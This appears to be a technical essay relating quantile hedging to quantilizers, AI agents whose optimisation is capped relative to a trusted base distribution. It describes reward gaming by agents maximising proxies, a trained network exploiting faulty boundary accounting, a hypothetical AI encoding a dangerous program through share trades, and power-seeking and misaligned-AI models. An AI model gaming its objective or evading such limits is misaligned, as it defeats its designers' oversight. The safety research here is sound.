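An extra unit of M adds g(x) to the chance of success, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the agent should raise M on the easiest tasks first. On the hardest tasks it should act as a person would.

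For example, suppose ordinary actions succeed half the time at 90 per cent of tasks, and once in a thousand attempts at the other 10 per cent, the hard tasks. To be certain of succeeding at every task, the agent needs an average M of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101.8. If it samples from γ on the hard tasks instead, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The agent then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and the limit on its expected hidden cost is 98 per cent lower.

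This problem resembles quantile hedging much more closely than an ordinary quantilizer does. The task is random and doesn't depend on what the agent does, some tasks are much harder to cover than others, and the agent fails mainly on the tasks it has given up. The benefit depends on being able to tell hard tasks from easy ones in advance, and on k holding for the hard tasks, where people's actions may be less familiar and less safe.

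### Where the case for restraint comes from

The Neyman–Pearson lemma carries over to choosing actions, but the hedging theorem does not provide a reason for restraint. Föllmer and Leukert's theorem assumes that the investor has too little money for a perfect hedge and shows how best to use what there is. By its criterion, more capital is never worse, and an investor who received the missing money could buy the perfect hedge. Likewise, a higher cap never lowers the goal-seeking agent's chance of success, so its own criterion gives it no reason to accept a lower one.

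The reason to quantilize has to come from what the designers assume about hidden costs, and different assumptions lead to opposite advice. If they know only that ordinary actions have a small hidden cost on average, and that no action is better than its score, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. But *When to use quantilization* also considers the case in which no action's hidden cost can exceed c. Every policy π is then guaranteed a value of at least E_π[U] − c, and maximising U maximises that guarantee.

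In the five-action example, an error budget of 1 allows a guarantee of no more than 4. If the designers also knew that no hidden cost could exceed 50, always taking action five would guarantee 50. The scores and the base distribution are the same in both cases, and the lemma ranks the actions in the same order.

According to the post, the costs-only assumption probably doesn't suit a fully general autonomous agent, whose actions may have enormous unforeseen effects, both good and bad. People's actions might be safe on average only because the good effects offset the bad, and an agent that selects by score could lose the good effects while keeping the bad. In that case, only plain imitation has a guarantee, as in the earlier case where errors cancel under γ.

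## When the pricing rule or the base distribution is itself in doubt

The Neyman–Pearson lemma needs two known measures. So far the investor has known both the probabilities P and the prices P*, and the designers of a quantilizer have known which base distribution γ to trust. If either is unsure, there is a family of limits instead of a single one. Mathematicians have worked out the investor's case in detail, and part of their work also applies to the agent.

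### A share whose volatility will jump

Föllmer and Leukert study a share whose volatility will jump on a fixed date to a new level drawn at random. After the jump, the seller of a call option can hedge it perfectly. Before the jump, nobody can trade in the new volatility, so market prices do not determine how much weight a pricing measure should give to each possible level. The pricing measures therefore differ only in how they treat the share price after the jump.

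The seller can still guarantee payment by superhedging, which means holding a portfolio that will be worth at least as much as the claim in every outcome. The minimum capital required is the highest expected value of the claim under any of the pricing measures. This amount can be very high. With the share and the strike both at 100 and a year to run, the Black–Scholes price of the call is 8 at a volatility of 20 per cent, 38 at 100 per cent, 87 at 300 per cent and 99 at 500 per cent. If the new volatility has no upper limit, full protection costs 100, the price of the share. The seller buys one share, waits for the jump, withdraws any capital not needed for the hedge, and hedges with the rest.

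Accepting a small risk greatly reduces the capital the seller needs here. Suppose the seller learns the new volatility immediately after the sale, and it is 20 per cent with probability 0.99 and 300 per cent with probability 0.01. Superhedging costs about 87. A seller with only 8 can hedge perfectly if the volatility is 20 per cent. If it is 300 per cent, 8 still covers every outcome in which the share ends below about 700. With no drift, the hedge fails in about one in 6,300 cases overall.

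When the jump comes later, the seller must also decide how much capital to have at each share price at which the jump might occur. Föllmer and Leukert show that, under the best plan, one more unit of capital would raise the chance of success by the same amount at every share price. After the jump, the seller uses the ordinary quantile hedge for the new volatility.

### A budget that must hold under every pricing measure

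In the general case, the investor chooses the selection function φ that maximises E[φ], subject to

E*[H·φ] ≤ V0 for every pricing measure P*,

and then superhedges the reduced claim H·φ. Statisticians call this testing a composite hypothesis, because the test must keep its false-alarm rate low under many distributions at once.

Föllmer and Leukert give a sufficient condition for φ to be optimal. Suppose there is a pricing measure P̃, called the worst-case measure, under which φ costs exactly V0, and a constant λ such that φ equals 1 where dP/dP̃ is above λH and 0 where it is below. If φ also stays within the budget under all the other pricing measures, it is optimal. This follows because, by the ordinary lemma, no selection function that stays within the budget under P̃ alone does better, and the extra limits can only rule out alternatives.

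In the four-state market, the investor owes 1 in every state and has 0.4. The states have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and tickets that pay 1 in a single state cost 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose a joint ticket that costs 0.5 and pays 1 in either state replaces the separate tickets for states two and three. A pricing measure can then divide the 0.5 between those two states in any way. The investor covers state one for 0.2 and spends the other 0.2 on four-tenths of a joint ticket, so the expected success ratio is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.7 with separate tickets.

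The worst-case measure prices state two at 0.3 and state three at 0.2, in proportion to their probabilities. Both states then have a ratio of 1, so the investor gains nothing by preferring one to the other. In the volatility-jump example, the worst-case measure puts extra weight on the volatilities at which more capital would most raise the chance of success.

Föllmer and Leukert also suggest using the method to set a price. A claim in an incomplete market has a range of prices that allow no riskless profit. To choose one, a seller would otherwise have to pick a pricing measure, which may be complicated. The seller can instead pick an acceptable risk of shortfall and charge the capital needed to keep the risk at that level, which typically lies inside the range.

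### Doubt about the probabilities

An investor may also be wrong about P. If no event's true probability differs from its probability under P by more than δ, the true chance of a successful hedge differs from the calculated chance by at most δ, whatever the budget. In the original four-state market, suppose the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the reverse of what the investor believes. The probability of the two covered states then falls from 0.7 to 0.3. This drop of 0.4 is the largest change in any event's probability.

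Bayraktar and Wang (2014), in *Quantile Hedging in a Semi-Static Market with Model Uncertainty*, consider an investor who has a set of possible models instead of a single P. The investor looks for the cheapest hedge whose expected success ratio is at least α under every model in the set.

The benefit of quantile hedging disappears if the set of admitted distributions is too large. In their first example, a share starts at 1 and can end anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the investor admits every distribution concentrated on finitely many prices. Any final price might then be almost certain, so the investor must cover a fraction α of the claim at every price, and the cost is exactly α times the cost of superhedging. If the investor instead requires a given probability of paying in full, any positive probability costs as much as superhedging.

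Their second example restricts the models. Among other conditions, no model may give a single final price a probability above 5 per cent, and the top and bottom quarters of the price range must each have a probability of at least 25 per cent. The cost is now a convex function of α, so the first reductions in the success ratio save the most money. The investor can gain by abandoning outcomes only if there is a trustworthy limit on how concentrated the probabilities can be.

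*Outperformance Portfolio Optimization via the Equivalence of Pure and Randomized Hypothesis Testing* (Leung, Song and Yang, 2011) proves a version of the lemma with a set of measures for gain and another for cost. The best selection function still ranks outcomes by a single ratio, between one worst-case measure of gain and one worst-case measure of cost. When outcomes tie, the investor may have to cover different fractions of them, whereas the same fraction is enough when there is only one measure of each kind.

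For instance, suppose the investor in the four-state market again has separate tickets but cannot tell whether the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 or the same numbers in reverse order. The worst-case measure mixes the two sets, with weight 1/3 on the first and 2/3 on the second. State two then has the highest ratio, and states one and four tie for second. The best hedge covers all of state two, 1/5 of state one and 8/15 of state four. Its expected success ratio is 0.43 under either set of probabilities, whereas the original hedge achieves 0.7 under one set and 0.3 under the other. An investor who knew nothing about the probabilities would cover 0.4 of the claim in every state.

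A plan that works under several models can also cost more than any of the plans made for the models separately. *On robust fundamental theorems of asset pricing in discrete time* (2020) gives a simple example, shown here with illustrative numbers. A share priced at 100 will rise or fall with equal probability, by 10 in one model and by 30 in the other. A claim pays 130 after a rise and 90 after a fall. A perfect hedge costs 110 in either model, but it holds two shares in the first and two thirds of a share in the second. An investor who doesn't know which model is right needs 120 to be sure of covering the claim, and holds one share.

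### When part of the base distribution is harmful

A mistake about γ can do much more damage than a mistake about P. Suppose a fraction δ of the base distribution consists of harmful actions. If their scores are typical, a quantilizer takes one with probability δ, just as a person would. If they score highest, the probability is

min(1, δ/q).

If δ is 1 per cent, the agent's chance of doing harm can reach 10 per cent at q = 0.1 and 100 per cent at q = 0.01. An error of δ in P changes the hedger's chance of success by at most δ, but the agent can select the part of γ that is wrong and multiply the error by up to 1/q.

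Because of this amplification, testing a base distribution takes many draws. To keep the chance of a harmful action below h, the designers need δ to be below q·h. If they inspect n independent draws and find none harmful, they can be 95 per cent confident that δ is below about 3/n, so they need about 3/(q·h) clean draws. To keep the chance of harm below 1 per cent, they need about 3,000 draws at q = 0.1 and 30,000 at q = 0.01. They must also be able to recognise a harmful action.

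If the designers know the average hidden cost k under γ and will accept an expected hidden cost of r, they can set q = k/r. For example, if k is 1 and r is 20, q is 0.05. Lowering q further tends to improve the agent's measured performance, but that measure doesn't reveal when harm occurs.

### Several candidate base distributions

The composite version of the lemma suggests what to do with several candidates, γ1 to γn. Suppose the designers believe that at least one of them is safe on average but cannot tell which. They can require the cost guarantee to hold against every candidate:

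E_π[c] ≤ E_γi[c]/q for every i and every cost function c ≥ 0.

By the same argument as for a single base distribution, this is equivalent to a density cap for each candidate. The caps combine into

π(a) ≤ m(a)/q, where m(a) is the smallest of γ1(a), ..., γn(a).

Let M be the sum of m(a) over all actions, which measures how far the candidates overlap. The agent's probabilities must add up to 1, but the caps limit their sum to M/q, so a policy can satisfy the caps only if M is at least q. In that case, the best policy ranks actions by proxy utility and gives each one its full cap, starting from the top, until the probabilities add up to 1. This is an ordinary quantilizer with base distribution m/M and fraction q/M.

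The table adds a second candidate to the five-action example, with q at 0.1.

| Action | Proxy utility | First candidate | Second candidate | Smaller of the two | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Three | 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Four | 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Five | 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

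The overlap M is 0.79. The second candidate never produces action five, which rules that action out and lowers the expected proxy utility from 13.5 to 3.8. In return, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times its value under the safer candidate. Any candidate can rule out a rare action in this way, even a very good one.

If the candidates overlap little, the designers must accept a loose cap. Two candidates with an overlap of 0.02 need a cap of at least 50, and at exactly 50 the agent has no room to optimise, because the only permitted policy is to sample from m/M. A hedger facing many pricing measures can always avoid this problem by covering less of the claim. The agent can't scale back in the same way, because its action probabilities must sum to one. An action known to be harmless, such as doing nothing, would solve the problem, because the agent could take actions from the overlap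 with total probability M/q and otherwise do nothing.

If the designers instead believe that every candidate is safe, they don't need the minimum. Any weighted average of the candidates also has an acceptable expected cost, so they can use whichever average gives the quantilizer the highest expected proxy utility. Adding a candidate then widens the agent's choices, whereas it narrows them if only one of the candidates is safe.

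### Where a trusted distribution might come from

The obvious source is human behaviour, which can make up for what the score leaves out. This works only for tasks that meet several conditions:

- An agent that is more selective than a person by a modest factor, 1/q, must be good enough for the task.
- Everything important must appear either in the score or in how people behave.
- The agent must not make rare, unnoticed benefits rarer.
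- The score must rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify leaving imitation behind.

The third condition is the hardest to check because ordinary actions may, as Taylor has suggested, have very large good and bad effects that offset each other. Suppose each human action has a one-in-a-million chance of doing a billion units of good and the same chance of doing a billion units of harm. The average size of the error in the score is then 2,000 units, and an error budget that large gives the designers no useful guarantee. If the harmful actions scored well and the beneficial ones badly, a 0.1-quantilizer would lose 10,000 units on average.

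In practice, designers would use a model trained to imitate people, such as a language model, which adds errors of its own. Suppose that 99 per cent of the model's output follows the human distribution and the other 1 per cent consists of actions no human would take. The standard training loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over examples of human behaviour, rises by only about 0.01, because each human action loses just 1 per cent of its probability. That increase is easy to overlook, but if the inhuman actions score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose only from them.

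A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is a safe base distribution. The designers would need to know that, for some ρ, the model gives no action more than ρ times the probability that people give it. The agent's expected hidden cost would then be at most ρ/q times the human average. Testing the model on human examples cannot establish the limit on probabilities, because the examples don't include actions that people don't take.

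A uniform distribution needs no human data, but it depends on how the designers list the options. Splitting one option into ten variants multiplies its weight by ten. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli study quantilizers with a uniform base, where one set of outcomes, B, contains n copies of a smaller set, A. For any utility function, they consider every way of reassigning its values among the outcomes. They prove that the versions that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the reverse by at least n to one. The same holds for agents that maximise utility, minimise it, choose at random among outcomes that meet a threshold, or take the best of several random draws.

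Their example is the game of Pac-Man, where one direction leads to immediate death and the other to either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Averaged over all six, a quantilizer with a uniform base survives with probability 2/3, by symmetry. Lowering q makes the agent more responsive to its utility function but does not change this average.

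Turner and Tadepalli are interested in the result because staying active and gaining resources usually keeps more outcomes reachable, so most utility functions favour such behaviour. If 99 per cent of possible outcomes require the agent to take control of something, a uniform base gives those outcomes a probability of 0.99, and a density cap relative to it offers no protection. The theorem is about most utility functions, so it does not show what an agent will do with the particular one its designers choose. It also assumes a uniform base, and people's actions are far from uniform.

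### Limits on an AI whose alignment is unknown

Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2026) limits an AI without a base distribution over its actions. A designer must decide which members of a population to treat. Treating someone is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving someone untreated is worth 0. The designer knows the average success rate in each group but not who will benefit. An AI can use further data to tell people apart, but it may be fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed.

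The designer can fix the fraction of each group that the AI treats, and can restrict the AI's data so that, given what the AI sees, a person's chance of benefiting always lies between two bounds.

Suppose treatment helps 4/9 of a group, and an AI with unrestricted data must treat exactly 4/9 of the group. An aligned AI treats everyone who benefits, for a payoff of 4/9 per member of the group. A misaligned one treats only people who don't benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted data, changing the treatment rate can only trade best-case gains for worst-case losses one for one. The rate limit still reduces the possible harm, since without it a misaligned AI could treat all of the 5/9 who don't benefit.

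Restricting the AI's data improves the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. If the data can never show that a person's chance of benefiting is below 1/3, and the AI treats 1/6 of the group, the best case is a gain of 1/6 and the worst is a loss of 1/18, a ratio of three to one. In a group where treatment usually fails, the best restriction allows data that identify the people treatment would help and limits data that identify the people it would not. Where treatment usually works, the best restriction does the reverse.

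As the designer becomes more cautious, they withdraw the AI first from the groups whose success rates are furthest from one half. If three groups have success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, the designer withdraws the AI from the 1/10 group first, then the 7/10 group, then the 4/9 group.

A treatment rate fixes how many people the AI treats but leaves it free to choose only the wrong ones. A density cap would instead limit how much more likely any one person is to receive treatment than under random selection. To guarantee that at least 1/3 of the treated people benefit, as the data restriction does, the cap in this group would have to be 1.2, because 1 − 1.2 × 5/9 = 1/3. But the cap also limits good selection, so even an aligned AI could benefit at most 1.2 × 4/9, or 53 per cent, of the people it treats. The average treatment would then be worth at most about 0.07, compared with 1 in the best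 case under the data restriction.

The data restriction does better because it relies on the designer knowing more. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer knows each group's success rate and can find or construct data with any bounds. A density cap requires no knowledge of what the AI can infer. Fudenberg and Liang's model also limits the harm from a single treatment to one unit, which excludes the rare disasters that quantilizers are meant to guard against.

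## Many decisions in a row under one budget

A density cap that is strict for one decision can become very loose over many. Taylor shows this with a two-round game. In each round, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform and q is 0.125.

If the agent quantilizes each round separately, it draws both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. Such pairs make up 1/64 of all pairs, so each becomes 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If the agent instead ranks whole pairs by their total and keeps the best eighth, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely. When the hidden harm lies entirely in pairs where both numbers exceed 0.875, the expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution if the agent quantilizes each round separately, and 8 times if it quantilizes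 the pair.

In this game, the extra risk adds little to the average total, which is 1 under the base distribution, 1.67 when the agent quantilizes the pair and 1.88 when it quantilizes each round. An agent that must treat the rounds separately can also keep the overall multiple to 8 by setting q to 0.354 in each round, which gives an average total of 1.65.

Over n decisions, the multiple can reach (1/q)^n. If q is 0.9, the agent discards only the worst tenth of its options each time, but after 100 decisions it may have made some sequences about 38,000 times as likely. To keep the overall multiple at 10, it could discard only the worst 2.3 per cent each time.

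### A program written in share trades

Quantilizing each decision separately is safe if the games are independent and their hidden costs add up. The average cost of each decision is then at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution, and the same bound holds for the total, however many decisions there are.

Taylor gives an example in which this assumption fails badly. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution makes the two equally likely. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. Suppose the AI sells exactly when the next bit in the code of a dangerous AI is a 1. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so designers who assume that the costs of separate trades add up would conclude that the AI is at most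 twice as costly as random trading. But if the code fills the whole record, random trading would produce it with probability 2^−1,000,000, and the AI produces it for certain.

Taylor doesn't expect a separate quantilizer to do this, because it ranks each trade on its own merits. The example is still a warning about the assumption, because the harm lies in the pattern of trades, and limiting each trade barely limits the pattern.

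### One success set for whole price paths

The hedger also makes many decisions, but the risk does not compound, because Föllmer and Leukert fix the capital once and define the success set over whole price paths. The investor then trades only to carry out that choice. A 1 per cent shortfall probability covers the entire period, whether the investor trades daily or continuously. If the investor instead accepted an independent 1 per cent chance of failure in each of 120 months, the probability of getting through all of them would be 0.30.

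Bouchard, Elie and Touzi (2008), in *Stochastic Target Problems with Controlled Loss*, show how to plan such a hedge step by step. They add a variable P_t, the probability of success given the prices so far. It starts at the required probability p and stays between 0 and 1. It is a martingale, so its expected future value always equals its present value. The investor chooses how strongly P_t reacts to each price move, and must cover the claim in every outcome where P_t ends above zero.

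This is equivalent to the original problem. If a strategy succeeds with probability p, its probability of success given the prices so far is a process of the required kind, which ends at 1 after a success and at 0 after a failure. Conversely, if the hedge succeeds wherever the final value P_T is above zero, its probability of success is at least the average of P_T, which is p, because P_T is never more than 1.

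In a complete market, the least capital needed is the minimum of E*[H·P_T] over all such processes, so P_T is the selection function φ from the static theorem. The step-by-step version also covers cases the static theorem does not, such as an investor whose own trades move the price. *A backward dual representation for the quantile hedging of Bermudan options* (2014) uses the same process for options the buyer may exercise on any of several dates. The seller must be covered on every date at which the process is still above zero, so a single success probability again applies to the whole period.

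Take the one-year put option from earlier, with its strike of 100. For a 70 per cent chance of success, the best hedge covers every outcome in which the share ends above 97.5. Bénézet and colleagues give the probability process for this hedge as

P_t = Φ((W_t − c)/√(T − t)), with c = −√T·Φ⁻¹(p),

where W_t is the random part of the share's movement so far. If the share stands at 115 after six months, P_t has risen from 0.70 to 0.93. If it stands at 94, P_t has fallen to 0.51.

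### Computing the process

A computer has to move P_t in steps, which is difficult because the best strategy may need P_t to react to price moves without limit near the final date, and because a step of any size may carry P_t below 0 or above 1. In their November 2026 paper, Bénézet and colleagues limit how strongly P_t can react, hold the reaction constant between decision dates, and stop P_t when it reaches 0 or 1. They prove that the error in the least capital shrinks at least as fast as h raised to any power below 1/8, where h is the time between decisions. If the problem already limits the reaction, the exponent can be anything below 1/4.

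These rates are slow. With an exponent of 1/8, halving the guaranteed error takes 256 times as many decision dates, and with 1/4 it takes 16 times as many. The errors fell faster in practice with a neural network trained to steer P_t. For the put at 70 per cent, the average error fell from 0.65 with 10 steps to 0.14 with 100. But the seller owes nothing in 66 per cent of outcomes, so the correct answer is only about 0.06, less than half the remaining error.

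One of their tests shows how an optimiser can exploit faulty accounting. The network was trained to minimise the average final value of P_t, which should be impossible to change because a martingale's average stays constant. But the program checked for exits only at the end of each step and moved any value outside the range back to 0 or 1. Starting from 0.8 with 30 steps, the trained network lowered the average to 0.69, apparently by making large moves where the correction at 1 would reduce it. Limiting the size of moves near the boundaries returned the average to 0.80.

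### The agent's running ratio

A quantilizer can spread a single cap over time in the same way. The derivation below assumes that the designers can specify the base distribution's action probabilities after any history.

At each step, the agent takes action a with probability π(a), and the base distribution gives that action probability γ(a). Both probabilities may depend on what has happened so far. Let L be the product of π(a)/γ(a) over all the actions taken. L equals the probability of the whole history under π divided by its probability under γ, because the environment responds to each action with the same probabilities in both cases, and these cancel.

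If γ chooses the next action, the expected value of the next ratio is

Σ γ(a) × π(a)/γ(a) = Σ π(a) = 1,

provided the agent never takes an action that γ rules out. L therefore starts at 1 and has constant expectation under γ. A density cap on whole histories requires L to end at or below 1/q. Multiplying by q gives a process, qL, that starts at q, has constant expectation under γ and must end at or below 1. It can't exceed 1 earlier either, because its present value is the average of its possible final values. These are the rules for the hedger's P_t, with q in place of p and γ in place of the objective measure.

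The expected proxy utility is E_γ[qL·U]/q, where L takes its final value and U scores the whole history. For any non-negative cost c that depends on the whole history, the guarantee is

E_π[c] = E_γ[L·c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q.

Costs no longer have to add up. In the trading example, the dangerous program has a probability of at most 2^−1,000,000/q.

The agent needs to track qL. When qL equals s, the agent may make its next action at most 1/s times as likely as it is under γ. If qL reaches 1, the agent is at the cap and must imitate γ from then on, much as an investor who has already secured the target stops trading.

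In the two-round game, an agent that quantilizes the pair names a first number x, then draws the second from the top fraction qL = x − 0.5 of the range. If x is 1, it draws from the top half. If x is 0.6, it draws from the top tenth. A poor first result leaves more of the cap unused, so the agent optimises harder in the second round.

### What a million trades can gain

Spending the cap gradually can gain much more than spending it all at once. Suppose the trading AI knows each minute whether buying or selling is better, and scores a point each time it makes the better trade. The table compares four policies.

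| Policy | Better trades in a million, on average | Largest multiple for any sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Random trading | 500,000 | 1 |
| Choosing the first six trades, then random trading | 500,003 | 64 |
| One cap of 100 on the whole sequence | about 501,330 | 100 |
| A separate 0.5-quantilizer for each trade | 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 |

The policy with one cap of 100 quantilizes over whole sequences with q = 0.01. At first it picks the better trade with probability about 0.5013, and it adjusts this probability as its score changes. Over so many trades, the score under random trading behaves almost like the random part of a share price, so qL follows nearly the same formula as the hedger's P_t.

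But even this policy achieves less than 0.3 per cent of the possible improvement. That is a lot to give up for protection against every conceivable pattern of trades, when most patterns are harmless. Taylor asks, without answering, whether some intermediate assumption about costs would permit separate quantilizing, or something like it, while still excluding the hidden program.

The running ratio also depends on an accurate γ. If the agent's model overstates the base probability of each action it takes by 1 per cent, the true value of L after 1,000 steps is about 21,000 times the recorded value. An agent that searches for high-scoring histories might find such errors, as the network did with the correction at the boundary.

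### Luck that the agent cannot reweight

In a complete market, the hedger can make P_t respond to any price move, because some trade pays off on that move. The agent's qL, by contrast, changes only when the agent acts, because a random event in the environment has the same probability under π and γ. The agent can take the event into account in its later actions, but it cannot make the event more likely.

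For example, suppose γ chooses equally often between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that pays 3 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. The best quarter of histories under γ are those in which the agent takes the risk and wins 3. With q at 0.25, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would select exactly these histories. A trader could buy a ticket that pays only on a win, but the agent cannot affect the coin. Its best policy is to always take the risk, which averages 1.5. That policy makes each risky history only twice as likely as under γ, although a multiple of 4 is permitted.

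The agent is thus like an investor in an incomplete market, where, as Föllmer and Leukert explain, trading cannot replicate every claim. Their investor can pay more to superhedge, but no increase in the cap would let the agent choose how the coin lands. The lemma gives the best policy directly only when every relevant difference between histories comes from the agent's own actions, as in the two-round game.

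### Limiting the time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy's version of the quantilizer for repeated decisions uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time. The model has a set of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. Kosoy assumes that the agent knows these probabilities and that there are finitely many states and actions.

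Each state may also carry a hidden penalty. The designers assume only that a reference policy σ, for example human behaviour, incurs an average penalty of at most k. Let Z_π(s) be the fraction of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps usually counting for less. The guaranteed value of π is

average reward under π − k × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)).

This is the guarantee for a single choice, with time spent in states replacing action probabilities. Kosoy calls a policy that maximises this guarantee "quantilal". Because penalties add up over time, the same multiple applies to the agent's whole lifetime and does not grow with the number of steps.

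Suppose state A has a reward of 0.5, state B has a reward of 1, and the agent must return to A after each step in B. The reference policy spends 10 per cent of its time in B. If k is 0.02, imitating it guarantees 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53. An agent that goes to B as often as possible spends half its time there, five times as much as the reference policy, so its guarantee is 0.75 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.65. An ordinary quantilizer that could choose states directly would always stay in B and guarantee 0.80. If k is above 0.05, imitation is best.

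Kosoy proves that a quantilal policy need not depend on the past, or on the date if each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* finds one with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the fractions of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. They must add up to 1, agree with the transition probabilities and be zero in states that the reference policy never visits. The program maximises the value guaranteed across the worst cases, one for each state, in which that state carries the entire penalty.

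The calculation takes time polynomial in the size of the decision process, but the process may be enormous. In the trading example, a state that recorded only the current share price would leave out the dangerous program. To attach a penalty to the program, the designers would have to include the file's contents in the state, and a million-bit file has 2^1,000,000 possible contents. The assumption that penalties add up is safe only if the states describe whatever might cause harm.

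### One random choice for a whole run

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Tom Everitt and colleagues use a Markov decision process in which the observed reward may be false in some states. They assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt in this way, rather than assuming a limit on the average penalty, and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. They measure regret, which is how much less true reward the agent receives than an agent that knew everything from the start. They prove that, without an assumption about which rewards are false, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

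For their simplest result, they assume that the agent can reach every state, can stay wherever it likes, and has many good states to choose from: for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. The agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)N). The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

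δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which keeps the average regret per step to at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1.

The agent draws at random only once, so its risk does not compound. It also draws among states rather than actions, which matters when many actions lead to the same corrupt state. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one, an agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that picks evenly between the two states ends up there half the time.

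In practice, an agent can rarely stay in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that samples whole policies. It finds high-scoring policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states, and favours those supported by more states, because policies chosen only for their high scores might all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The resulting bound does not assume that the agent can stay where it likes, but it is weak if the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards. The agent must also estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state, and Everitt and colleagues say that the agent is unsuitable for practical use.

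They tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard method that maximises observed reward, averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, which is close to the 0.72 expected from choosing evenly among the five high-scoring tiles. With one goal tile, it averaged 0.38 at the lowest threshold and 0.05 at the highest. Most tiles had a reward of 0.1, so the grid did not satisfy the assumption that good states are common. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

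Everitt and colleagues' agent needs no reference policy, but it visits every state before choosing. This is acceptable only because their model has no traps and limits the loss at each step to 1. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, never enters a state that the reference policy always avoids. Its guarantee holds however large the penalty in a rare state is, as long as the reference policy's average penalty is at most k.

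## Selecting among sampled answers and game plays

Everitt and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid of 25 tiles. A 2019 test used harder tasks, with recordings of human play as the base distribution. Since then, most work on limited selection has studied language models, which can produce many candidate answers for a program to choose from.

### Quantilizing human game play

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) changed the scoring of three standard test environments so that the agent's score no longer matched good performance.

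| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy score | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying upright and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers.

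To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. Carey describes the method with values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximisers on every task. Only the hopper quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations, and the quantilizers for Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

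This is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks in which the proxy never underrates an action, as Taylor's guarantee requires. Carey proves that if actions can be better than their scores by up to c, the guarantee falls by (1/q − 1)·c, which is 99c at q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, c is unbounded. A shortage of data may explain part of the result. The top 1 per cent of the demonstrations is about 38 recordings for the hopper but only four for pinball, and a network trained on so few examples may not reproduce the behaviour it was trained to copy.

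### The best of n answers

A program can draw n answers from a language model, score them with a reward model (a model trained to predict how good an answer is) and return the highest-scoring one. As noted earlier, this best-of-n sampling satisfies the density cap of a 1/n-quantilizer.

We can compare the two methods by replacing each score with its percentile x under the base distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of n answers lies below x only if all n answers do, which has probability x^n. The best answer's percentile therefore has density n·x^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw. This density reaches n only at x = 1, whereas a 1/n-quantilizer has density n throughout the top 1/n and zero below it.

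| | Best-of-10 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Mean percentile | 0.909 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence from the base distribution | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| Mean squared density ratio | 5.26 | 10 |

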